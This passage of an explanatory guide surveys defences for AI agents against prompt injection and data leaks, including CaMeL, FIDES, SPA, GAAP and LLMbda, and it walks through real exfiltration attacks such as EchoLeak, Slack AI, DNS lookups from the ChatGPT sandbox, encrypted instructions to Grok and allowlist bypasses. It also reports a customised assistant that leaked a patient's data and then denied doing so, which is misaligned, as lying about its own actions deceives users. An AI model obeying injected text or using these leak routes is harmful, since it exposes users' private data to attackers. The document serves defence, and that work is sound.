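
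They also report that isolation improved a small open model, UI-TARS, from 24.4% to 29.0% on the whole benchmark. But the 29.0% is based on three attempts per task. Counting only first attempts and scoring the benchmark in the same way gives about 22%, so isolation seems to have slightly lowered this model's performance.

The isolated agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. A variant based on FIDES, in which the planner produces one step at a time without seeing the results, used 29.6 times as many.

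No text on the screen can add an action to the plan, but a false description can make the agent take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Plans for web tasks usually include a step that dismisses cookie banners, so the researchers designed an advertisement to look like a cookie banner. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site.

Two defences failed to stop these attacks reliably. Checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code caught the fake banner in simple advertisements but missed it in a more elaborate format. Having other models check the vision model's answer didn't stop an attack that made tiny changes to an advertisement's pixels. Policies on tool calls are hard to apply here because a click may log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer.

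### Passing work from one agent to another

Large applications often divide work among several agents, with a main agent calling the others as tools. Suppose the clinic has one agent that reads email and another that sends it, both protected by CaMeL. The reading agent summarizes the insurer's email for the main agent, which includes the summary in its instructions to the sending agent. The sending agent's planner treats those instructions as the user's, so an injection in the summary can change its plan.

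Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrated it with three CaMeL agents based on GPT-5.2. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database didn't change the plans of the main agent or the database agent, but it led the messaging agent to add an email that sent the summary to an outsider.

They also proved that if agents can pass any tool's result to any other tool or agent, every system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted text has some user request that exposes it to this problem. Protecting each agent separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

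Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every call between agents into a message that the receiving planner can read and a set of variables that it can't. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. In the clinic's case, the message would tell the sending agent to send the supplied text to the supplied address, and the summary would be a variable.

The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides each setting's tools among two to four agents. They used no policies on values, so the attack figures measure only how well the plans are protected. In the table, "separate" means each agent has its own CaMeL protection.

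| Model | Attacks: none | Attacks: separate | Attacks: multi-CaMeL | Tasks: none | Tasks: separate | Tasks: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

Every attack that succeeded against separately protected agents was a case of boundary laundering. They were rare, but the benchmark's injections were not written to exploit this weakness. An attacker who knew about it would probably succeed more often.

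Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional loss of usefulness from multi-CaMeL modest for the strongest models. That is true of Claude Fable 5, which refused more than half of the harmless tasks but completed 84.4% of the others with either form of CaMeL. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost another 13 to 16 percentage points with multi-CaMeL, which would matter to most developers.

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on this benchmark, so adding CaMeL only made it less useful. That doesn't show GPT-5.5 is safe without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt had some success against every frontier model.

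### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies as the program runs, so it may block a step after earlier steps have sent messages or changed records. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the program runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, which represents every path the program could take. A model checker then searches the machine for paths that violate the policies.

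The clinic might require Ana's confirmation before the assistant cancels a visit. CaMeLoT would express this as

AG(*cancel* ⇒ *confirmed*),

where AG means "at every point on every path". If any path reaches the cancellation without a confirmation, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the planner can write a new program. The planner can safely see the counterexample because no tool has run yet, so it contains no outside text. This relaxes the idea that the planner gets only one try, without exposing it to the email.

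On the 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, CaMeLoT completed 51 and CaMeL completed 49. Both blocked the same 17 tasks. This test shows how far the two systems agree, but provides little evidence of how well they resist attacks. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules on tool calls before the program runs. Other rules depended on facts known only at run time, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL still has to enforce those.

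Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a simulated security team, each breaking a different rule. One plan isolated a computer without human approval, and another opened an incident ticket and never resolved it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. A large difference was expected, because the researchers chose most of the rules for their focus on the order of steps, which CaMeL's checks on individual calls can't easily express.

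### Which boundary the split protects

These designs keep outside text separate from the user's instructions, but they don't hide the developer's instructions from the user, because the planner reads both the system prompt and the user's message. CaMeL assumes that both are trustworthy. If the clinic leaves its staff rule in the planner's prompt, a patient can ask about it, and the planner can write the answer into its program as ordinary text. A stranger's email that Ana pastes into the chat would also count as part of her request, unless the clinic provided a separate field for attachments and sent its contents only to the quarantined model.

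The split can also limit what an intermediary sees. Foerster and colleagues suggest renting a powerful model for planning and running the quarantined model locally. The clinic's gateway would then receive the receptionist's request but not the insurer's email or Ana's record. The request would still show that Ana is a patient unless the clinic replaced her name with a reference number.

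## Labelling data and checking where it flows

Keeping the insurer's email away from the planner prevents the email from determining the assistant's actions, but carrying out the plan can still send a fact to the wrong person. CaMeL guards against this with tags, a form of information-flow control, which is a technique much older than language models. Software labels each piece of data, works out a label for anything derived from it, and checks the labels before each action.

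### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning set out the theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Labels have an order, and information may flow only to a place whose label is at least as restrictive as its own. If the labels are public and secret, the clinic may copy its public opening hours into Ana's secret record but may not copy her secret diagnosis onto its public website. Integrity labels work the same way, with untrusted as the more restrictive label.

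Anything derived from two sources gets the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both of theirs. A lattice is an order in which such a label always exists. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data, and the rule for combining *x* and *y* is

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

When data from two sources is combined, only people who may read both may read the result. An integrity label can similarly list everyone who might have written the data. The result's integrity label includes everyone on either source's list, because any of them could have influenced the result.

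Suppose the clinic's assistant summarises Ana's record and the insurer's email together.

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's record | Ana, staff | Yes |
| The insurer's email | Staff, insurer | No |
| A summary of both | Staff | No |

The assistant may show the summary to the receptionist but may not send it to the insurer. It may not send it to Ana either, because the clinic never gave her permission to read the insurer's email. The summary is untrusted because the email is untrusted, even though Ana's record is trusted.

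These labels depend on a text's sources, not its content. A summary that mentions only the date of Ana's visit has the same label as one that mentions her epilepsy. To answer the insurer, the clinic needs finer labels. It could store the visit date in a separate field and, once Ana consents, add the insurer to that field's readers. Staff and the insurer would then be allowed to read a reply based on that field and the email, so the assistant could send it.

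### A check before each action

Carrying labels along while a program runs is known as taint tracking. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy for that tool. The Microsoft researchers behind *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* use two basic rules:

- An action with consequences, such as cancelling a visit, must depend only on trusted data.
- A message may go out only if everyone who will receive it may read the data in it, so that *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of recipients and *S* is the set of permitted readers.

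The clinic needs both rules because a forged email that gets Ana's visit cancelled breaks only the first, while a diagnosis mistakenly added to a reply the receptionist requested breaks only the second.

The researchers trust the user and the system prompt, as CaMeL does. They treat the system prompt as public, so their rules don't protect the clinic's staff rule if it is in that prompt. By default, the rules cover only tool calls, not replies to the user.

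### When one model call has read everything

A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, so the labels only get more restrictive as the conversation continues. Suppose the receptionist's assistant opens Ana's record and then another patient's. Only staff may read both, so the assistant can no longer email Ana, even to tell her the time of her own visit. If it then reads the insurer's email, its context becomes untrusted and it can't book anything.

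Loosening the rule would require determining which inputs affected the output, which is hard with a language model. The rule's caution is at least partly justified, because Fairoze and colleagues recovered secrets from replies unrelated to those secrets.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a more permissive method that Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their system looks for a smaller set of messages that would lead to a similar response. It then generates the response again from those messages alone and combines only their labels. If the receptionist asks for the clinic's opening hours, the system can leave out both patients' records and produce an answer with a public label. A small leak may remain, because the system examines all the messages when choosing which to keep, and its choice could depend on a secret. The method also can't help when the answer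 needs restricted data.

### Hidden variables and restricted answers

FIDES, the Microsoft researchers' own design, tries to keep restrictive data out of the planner's context. When a tool returns a value whose label is more restrictive than the context's, FIDES stores that value in a hidden variable, as in the Dual LLM pattern, but leaves the other values visible. For example, the planner might see an email's date but not its body.

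A tool call and its arguments can have different labels. The clinic could require a message's recipient to come from trusted data but allow untrusted text in the body. The assistant could then forward the insurer's email to a doctor without the planner reading it.

Sometimes the planner has to know something about a hidden value before it can continue. It can open the variable, which gives the context the variable's label, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed format. Suppose the receptionist asks the assistant to check the latest emails and book an appointment if someone has requested one:

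1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES hides the bodies of the emails.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any email requests an appointment, and allows only "yes" or "no".
3. The planner opens the answer.
4. If it is "yes", the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into another hidden variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the booking tool.

The answer in step 3 comes from untrusted text, so the strict rule would block the booking. FIDES therefore records the answer's format in its label, and the clinic can write a policy that accepts a yes-or-no answer but not free text. Treating untrusted data as trusted in this way is called endorsement. The equivalent for confidentiality is declassification, which lets more people read the data.

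### What FIDES achieved

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

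Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Adding checks stopped every injection against both agents but made them less useful. Hiding data recovered some of the lost usefulness.

Travel was an exception because the policies allowed many of its tools to run on untrusted data, so the ordinary agent could use them freely. GPT-4o also often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

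Some failures were intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule about trust forbids.

The zeros exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had counted wrongly, and attacks that changed some text without changing the agent's plan or revealing anything private. A false summary of the insurer's email could therefore still reach the receptionist. The tests also didn't enforce fixed answer formats, and FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was secret. The results are good evidence for the checks but provide little evidence about whether restricted answers are safe.

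### Measuring a release in bits

A fixed format limits how much each answer can reveal. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and a choice from four categories carries at most 2.

These small amounts add up. Ana's nine-digit insurance number has a billion possible values, so thirty yes-or-no answers could reveal all of it (log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 29.9), for example if each one showed which half of the remaining range contained the number. Learning *k* bits can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing a secret by at most 2ᵏ, so ten answers could improve a blind guess at Ana's number from one in a billion to about one in a million.

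FIDES's labels don't include this count. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so 30 answers in the planner's context have the same format label as one. The clinic would need a separate counter for each secret, maintained across conversations.

A count of bits also doesn't measure how sensitive an answer is. "Does Ana have epilepsy?" has a one-bit answer, and that bit may be all the insurer wants. The count doesn't measure the risk to integrity either, since a single false "yes" could cancel her visit. The clinic should therefore decide which questions the assistant may answer, as well as how many.

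### Labels that last between requests

An assistant that keeps data from earlier work must keep the data's labels too. *SPA* describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch a supplier's invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The agent can follow the right steps and still send the money to the attacker.

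SPA stores each result with its label and gives later planners only a description, such as "invoice from Monday". For each request, the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Ordinary code then follows the labels through the plan, including its branches and loops, and rejects the plan if any step breaks a policy. SPA retrieves the stored value and its original label only when the plan runs.

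The planner gets one attempt and is never given the reason a plan failed. This prevents it from revising an unsafe plan until the plan passes, but it probably also makes some tasks fail when a harmless correction would have let them succeed.

In tests with a fixed kind of injection, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version with several linked requests. The flow checks lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked version. Most of the loss came from plans that used outside data in actions requiring trusted data. SPA would stop the payment to the attacker's account, but for the same reason it would stop a legitimate payment whose account number came from an invoice. The clinic could avoid this by keeping its suppliers' account numbers in a trusted list.

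Hiding the stored values did little harm. When a later request needed an available earlier result, SPA retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with flow checks and 95.4% without them.

### Asking for fewer approvals

When a check fails, the application can ask a person to approve the action instead of refusing it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests made information-flow control look worse than it is. Those tests compared a protected agent that could not ask for approval with an unprotected agent that could act freely. In practice, many products ask the user to approve every consequential action, and labels can show which of those requests are unnecessary.

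They measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* approvals, and the total number of approvals across all completed tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES but tells the planner about the labels and policies. The planner also has to justify opening a hidden variable and list the actions it expects to take afterwards.

Prudentia can prompt the user to endorse data instead of approving each action. Suppose a doctor emails the receptionist a list of ten appointments to book. The assistant needs ten approvals if it opens the untrusted email, and only one if the receptionist endorses the email first. But endorsement makes a mistake more harmful, because an instruction that the receptionist overlooks in the email becomes trusted too.

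Kolluri and colleagues ask for approval of each disclosure instead of offering the same shortcut for declassification, because whether releasing private data is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. This fits Nissenbaum's account of privacy, under which the insurer may receive the date of Ana's visit for one purpose but not another.

On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals than FIDES did, and it reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, a web benchmark whose tasks an agent can plan without reading outside data. These tests assume that there is no attack and that the user approves every necessary request, so they don't measure how often a tired user would approve a harmful one.

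### Permissions for each private fact

A label such as "secret" is too broad for a personal assistant that has to give a passport number to an airline but not to a restaurant. GAAP, the system described in Stanley, Verma and colleagues' *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), labels each private item by name and stores the user's decisions about who may receive it. If the assistant tries to give the user's insurance number to a new recipient, GAAP prompts the user for a decision and saves it.

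GAAP also keeps a log of earlier disclosures. Suppose Ana's assistant gives her insurance number to a clinic's booking site. A week later, the assistant downloads a confirmation from that site to send to her brother. The confirmation might contain the number, so GAAP labels it with everything the site has received and checks whether her brother is allowed to receive those items. Without the log, Ana would have to notice for herself that the confirmation might reveal her number.

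GAAP doesn't depend on the model or the user's prompt being free of attacks. In the researchers' tests, it blocked every disclosure attack and reduced task completion by up to 10%. It protects only confidentiality, so an injection could still make the assistant book the wrong appointment. It also treats the prompt as public, so it can't protect a diagnosis that Ana types into a request. Users have to refer to private facts by name and let the software look them up.

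Other attacks obtain private facts through requests that don't look like requests for information. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes an attacker who shares a page of true and false statements about someone and asks the agent to clean it up. The statements the agent doesn't delete are probably true. In a second attack, the attacker invites the agent to fill in part of a shared document. In a third, the attacker makes the request through one channel and collects the answer through another. The three attacks obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items when the agent had a detailed prompt with instructions to check identity and consent.

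The FlowSeal defence labels records by their source and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When necessary, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output. This model doesn't receive the conversation, so an attacker can't prompt it directly. Across eight attacks, FlowSeal limited leakage to at most 3.3% of items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

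FlowSeal is less restrictive than a strict rule about readers because it can release a harmless message from an agent that has read private data. But it relies on a model to recognise which messages are harmless, and the model can make mistakes. Its threat model also excludes prompt injection, so the clinic would need another defence against forged instructions in email.

### Secrets that affect the choice of action

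FIDES's formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. For any fixed sequence of actions with effect *g* on the data, explicit secrecy requires that if two starting states *d*₁ and *d*₂ look the same to an outsider, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also look the same. It doesn't cover what the outsider can learn from the agent's choice of sequence.

Suppose the assistant sends the insurer "1" if Ana has epilepsy and "0" if she doesn't. Neither message contains text from her record, so both pass the check, but the insurer still learns whether she has epilepsy. Noninterference would forbid this. The Microsoft researchers consider it too restrictive because enforcing it would essentially ban the agent from taking any outwardly visible action after reading a secret.

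A more careful system also labels an action according to the condition that led to it. This would block the message in the example, but a program can get around a simple version of the rule, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. Their example concerns a bank balance and can be adapted to the clinic:

```
flag = True
temp = True
if diagnosis == "epilepsy":
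    temp = False
if temp:
    flag = False
if flag:
    send_email(insurer, "Please call the clinic")
```

The table shows what happens if the software labels a variable as secret only when a secret condition actually changes it.

| Step | If Ana has epilepsy | If she has asthma |
|---|---|---|
| First test | `temp` becomes false and secret | `temp` stays true and public |
| Second test | `flag` stays true and public | `flag` becomes false and public |
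| Third test | The assistant sends the email | The assistant sends nothing |

When Ana has epilepsy, the program skips the line that would change `flag`. The software therefore never marks `flag` as secret, although its value depends on the diagnosis. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's label tracking has this flaw. To exploit this, an outsider would still have to get the planner to write such a program, which is hard if the planner never reads untrusted text.

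### A guarantee for programs that models write

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to prevent these leaks. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can copy the conversation to ask a single question and then discard the copy, or it can clear the conversation completely. This lets a developer isolate untrusted text without building a fixed pair of models into the system. If a secret condition would lead the program to add a message to a public conversation, LLMbda stops the program.

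The researchers proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. They used Lean, software that checks each step of a proof. The proof covers the interpreter that calls the model, so the working software is less likely to differ from the system in the theorem.

The guarantee allows one kind of leak, since a secret may affect whether the program finishes. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the probabilities that it doesn't finish with two different secrets, the total variation distance between what an observer sees in the two cases is at most

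(*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2.

If the program always finishes, the distance is 0 and the observer learns nothing. If it fails 10% of the time with one diagnosis and 30% with the other, the distance can be as high as 0.2.

Repeated runs can make this leak much larger. CaMeL runs its programs inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and Garby and colleagues point out that a loop can repeat this until it has revealed the whole secret.

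On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda was about as useful as CaMeL with its policies turned off, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Turning those policies on halved CaMeL's usefulness. LLMbda's result is promising but covers only one of the benchmark's four settings.

Developers can still make exceptions in LLMbda by explicitly endorsing data, and a reviewer can find each exception in the program. This is harder with FIDES because, Garby and colleagues argue, an intended release and a real leak can look the same in a given run.

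### When a refusal reveals the secret

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) asks whether an injection can reveal anything that the ordinary task couldn't, which is a narrower test than noninterference. He compares the agent under attack with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted text. If the clinic already gives visit dates to any insurer with a valid claim, an injection causes a new leak if it obtains a diagnosis, but not if it obtains only a visit date.

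This definition permits useful disclosures without a separate release policy for each task, but it doesn't limit how quickly information gets out. Suppose the ordinary agent tells an outsider whether a guess at Ana's insurance number is correct. The outsider could find the number with enough guesses, so an injection that reveals all nine digits at once still satisfies the definition. Dongol also gives a stricter definition that excludes this case.

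The study proves results for 25 small example agents in Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker. In one example, a CaMeL-style check refuses every message that contains private data. The agent is secure if the attacker sees only sent messages, but it can leak if the attacker also sees the refused requests, because the quarantined model may have put private data in them.

A refusal can reveal a secret even when the only detail it includes is the name of the blocked tool. Suppose Ana's settings determine whether the assistant may share her record with researchers. A stranger's email makes the assistant try the sharing tool, and the stranger gets an automatic reply that the tool isn't permitted. The stranger now knows that Ana's settings don't allow sharing, although the assistant shared nothing from her record.

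The clinic should therefore keep the details of refusals in a log that only staff can read. Hiding them isn't always enough. An injection might tell the model to request a permitted web page if Ana has epilepsy and a forbidden one if she doesn't. Anyone who can see whether the request for the permitted page arrives can work out her diagnosis.

Dongol proves that, under certain conditions, an application can prevent such leaks by removing every tool that an injection could use before the agent reads untrusted text, and withholding those tools for the rest of the session. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call, that the secret doesn't affect when the model obeys, and that outsiders can't see refusals or the timing of the agent's steps. The rule also restricts legitimate work, since an assistant that loses its email tool when it opens the insurer's message can't reply.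 The application can return the tools in a new session, provided that the model retains nothing from the old one.

An AI coding tool generated the proofs, and Isabelle checked them. A wrong proof is therefore a smaller risk than a real application that doesn't meet the proof's assumptions.

### Who assigns the labels

All of these systems need correct initial labels. The clinic's records system already lists who may open each record, and the assistant can copy that list. For an email, FIDES takes the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. The clinic can trust a sender's address only if the mail server has verified it, and even then the body of the email is outside text.

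Labelling was easier in the FIDES tests than it would be at a clinic. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A clinic doesn't know which fields an attacker will use, so it should treat every field an outsider can change as untrusted, including the name on a booking form.

SPA leaves the labels and policies to whoever deploys the agent. GAAP prompts users to confirm their private facts and relies on shared descriptions of what each tool does with the data it receives. The clinic would probably need a mixture of these approaches, with its records staff deciding who may read each field, its developers labelling the tools, and Ana deciding which of her data her insurer may receive.

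Somebody complains when a label is so strict that the assistant refuses a reasonable request, but nobody notices the leak when a label is too loose, because the assistant still works normally. Staff will therefore tend to ask for looser labels over time. The clinic can limit this by giving new data a strict label by default and requiring a second person to approve any change that adds a reader.

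## Closing the ways out: links, tools and network access

If a label is too permissive, or the model acts on a forged email, Ana's diagnosis can end up in a reply or a tool call that shouldn't contain it. The forger isn't in the chat, so the diagnosis can reach them only if there is a route out of the application. The clinic can close many of those routes with ordinary code.

### How data leaves an assistant

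Someone in the chat who shouldn't have the information, such as Ana's brother, can get it directly from the reply. An outsider needs the application to contact a machine that the outsider controls, often through a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a site the full address it requests, and that sites commonly log those addresses. An address can therefore carry data as well as identify a page.

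Suppose a receptionist asks the clinic's assistant to summarise the insurer's email and check it against Ana's record. The email is forged and contains an instruction to add a link to a claim form, with the patient's diagnosis at the end of the address. The model writes a good summary and adds a link labelled "claim form", with an address that is on the forger's site and ends in "epilepsy". If the receptionist clicks the link, the forger can read the diagnosis in the site's log. If the model adds an image instead, the browser requests it as soon as the reply appears, without a click.

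An ordinary link can have the same effect in a messaging app. Many of these apps fetch a linked page to show a preview, and the security company PromptArmor points out that this sends the same request as a click. Willison (2024) reports in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that applications that post messages to Slack can turn previews off.

Attackers can also use an agent's tools to send out private data. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes an attack on Notion's agent in which hidden text in a PDF made the agent read a client list and put it into a web search. The search tool also accepted web addresses, so the query could carry the list to the attacker's site.

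| Route | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | Check who is reading, and keep unneeded data out of the context | The assistant can answer fewer questions |
| A link or image in the reply | Show only addresses that the application supplies | Users can't open outside sources or see their pictures |
| A link preview | Turn previews off | Links appear without a title or picture |
| A page fetch or web search | Use stored copies, or only addresses already known to be public | Some pages are old or unavailable |
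| A message, or a record that others can read | Fix the recipients in code, or ask a person | Work slows down, and staff must add new recipients |
| Code that the assistant runs | Block all network traffic, including name lookups | The code can't download data or software |

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted text supplies the instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the outward communication delivers it. Removing any one of them breaks the chain:

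- An assistant that reads strangers' email but has no private data may follow a malicious instruction, but it has nothing to steal.
- An assistant that reads only records written by staff gives the attacker nowhere to put the instruction.
- An assistant that shows plain text to the receptionist and has no outside tools may write a misleading summary, but the diagnosis goes no further than the receptionist.

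Willison thinks the route for sending data out is the easiest part of these attacks to remove without making the assistant far less useful. He reports that vendors usually fix the attacks by blocking that route, which suggests they agree.

The rule concerns theft by an outsider, so the clinic still needs separate controls on actions such as cancelling a visit.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system breaks the rule. A mailbox holds private messages, receives text from strangers and sends mail, so one tool can supply all three parts. The parts don't have to be present at the same time. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a report on Microsoft's Copilot, describes a web page that wrote an attacker's instruction into the assistant's long-term memory, where it stayed for later conversations. Handling strangers' mail and patients' records in separate sessions therefore helps only if the sessions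 share no memory.

### Six attacks on working products

Security researchers demonstrated all of the following attacks.

**Slack AI** answers questions by searching a workplace's messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed in 2024 that Slack AI combined a user's private messages with posts from public channels the user had never joined. An attacker could post an instruction in a public channel with no other members. When the user asked for a key stored in a private channel, Slack AI replied with a false error message and a link that contained the key. The attack required the user to click the link, but the reply cited only the private channel, so the user had little reason to suspect that the attacker's post had influenced it.

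Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient, because all members may read public channels. This reply did not address the attack, which used public text to obtain private text. Slack (2024) later said the attack required an existing account in the workspace and "very limited and specific circumstances".

**EchoLeak**, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed neither an account nor a click. An outsider sent an employee an email, and Copilot later retrieved it along with internal documents to answer the employee's question. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this a scope violation. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past three defences:

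1. A classifier for injections missed the email, because it read like a request to its human recipient.
2. A filter removed links written in the usual notation but missed another notation, which gives the address separately at the end of the reply.
3. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses. The attacker's image request went through that service.

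In the 2025 case described earlier, the data leaked through GitHub's connector, which lets an assistant work with code repositories. Willison points out that this one connector could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can see. A filter on links wouldn't have stopped the leak, because the data left through a normal feature of the product. A developer could have prevented it by giving the connector a key for the public repository alone.

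ChatGPT runs programs in an isolated environment called a code sandbox. OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections from it, but programs could still look up the names of websites. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains how these lookups could leak data. A lookup passes the requested name along a chain of servers, and an attacker who owns the last part of the name can read the rest. For example, looking up a name that starts with "ana-ruiz-epilepsy" would send those words to the attacker even if the program could never connect to the site.

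In the demonstration, a customised version of ChatGPT acted as a personal doctor. It sent a patient's name and its medical assessment to the researchers' server, then denied sending anything when the user asked. The malicious instructions came from the assistant's builder. In another version, the user pasted them in as a productivity tip. An instruction hierarchy would have given little protection in either case, because the instructions came from a role the model is supposed to obey.

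Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes how Grok leaked a user's data when asked to summarise a web page. The page contained encrypted text, the key and directions for decrypting it. Filters couldn't read the encrypted text, but Grok decrypted it by running code. Grok then followed the instructions it contained and opened an address that included the user's name, rough location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation. Adversa AI, which sells a defence against such attacks, emphasises that models treat the output of their own code as trusted. That explains why Grok followed the instructions, but the leak also depended on Grok being able to open an address containing the data without asking the user.

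A similar report that August concerned Copilot. The victim clicked a link to Copilot's own site, and an undocumented setting immediately ran a prompt contained in the link. Copilot therefore received the attacker's text as the user's own message. It could search the victim's connected Gmail account, encode what it found and fetch an address containing the result. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) attributes the flaw to the enterprise version, but Varonis, which discovered it, names Copilot Personal. United Nations University also says this particular attack didn't affect the enterprise product.

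| Case | What the vendor failed to separate | What the vendor changed | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Public posts from private messages | A patch on 20 August 2024, with no details | Slack had no evidence of any |
| EchoLeak | Outside email from internal files | A fix on Microsoft's servers in May 2025; Copilot also began removing such links and images from incoming content | None seen |
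| GitHub connector | Public issues from private repositories | Willison mentions no change | Willison mentions none |
| ChatGPT sandbox | The sandbox from the internet | A fix, complete on 20 February 2026 | No evidence of any |
| Grok | Web pages from the user's instructions | No fix by 20 August 2026 | Adversa AI reports only its own tests |
| Copilot Personal | Text in a link from the user's own request | A patch on 18 August 2026 | Varonis saw none |

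The last column is only moderately reassuring, because customers may be unable to detect these attacks. ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's research agent, sent data from OpenAI's servers, so, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains, the request might never appear in the user's browser records or the customer's own monitoring.

### Filters and lists of permitted sites

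An output filter can search a reply for private data or remove anything that could transmit it. A search for "epilepsy" misses paraphrases, just as a search for system-prompt text does, and would also miss encoded text like that in the Copilot attack.

A filter can remove every outside link and image without recognising the secret, but it has to recognise every kind of link. The EchoLeak attack got past a filter that didn't recognise them all. The clinic could avoid this problem by filtering the reply after its software has converted it into a web page, because links written in different notations then all have the same form.

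An allowlist permits requests only to named sites. This blocks a forger's own site, but attackers have found several ways around it:

- A permitted site may pass requests on. EchoLeak used Teams this way, and TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports that a 2026 attack called SearchLeak used a flaw in Bing.
- A permitted site may accept data from anyone. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own service, so attackers could have it upload files there under their account.
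- A permitted site may change hands. Salesforce still allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers bought it.

The list therefore has to account for who can read the data each site receives. The clinic can probably work this out for a few sites of its own, but not for the whole web. OpenAI adds that strict lists produce frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them.

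### Checking the exact address

OpenAI instead checks the whole address. A separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds in public. ChatGPT may load a recorded address automatically. If the address hasn't been recorded, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. An address that the model has made from Ana's diagnosis is unlikely to have been recorded, whatever site it is on.

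A small leak remains because the choice of address can carry information. If a forger publishes a page for each of 500 diagnoses and the crawler records them all, the model can reveal Ana's diagnosis by opening the matching page. That request leaks about 9 bits (log₂ 500).

Willison describes how Ayush Paul used a similar method on Claude. Claude's page-fetching tool accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. Paul exploited the permission to follow links on fetched pages by using a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following those links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages, which also makes it less useful for ordinary browsing.

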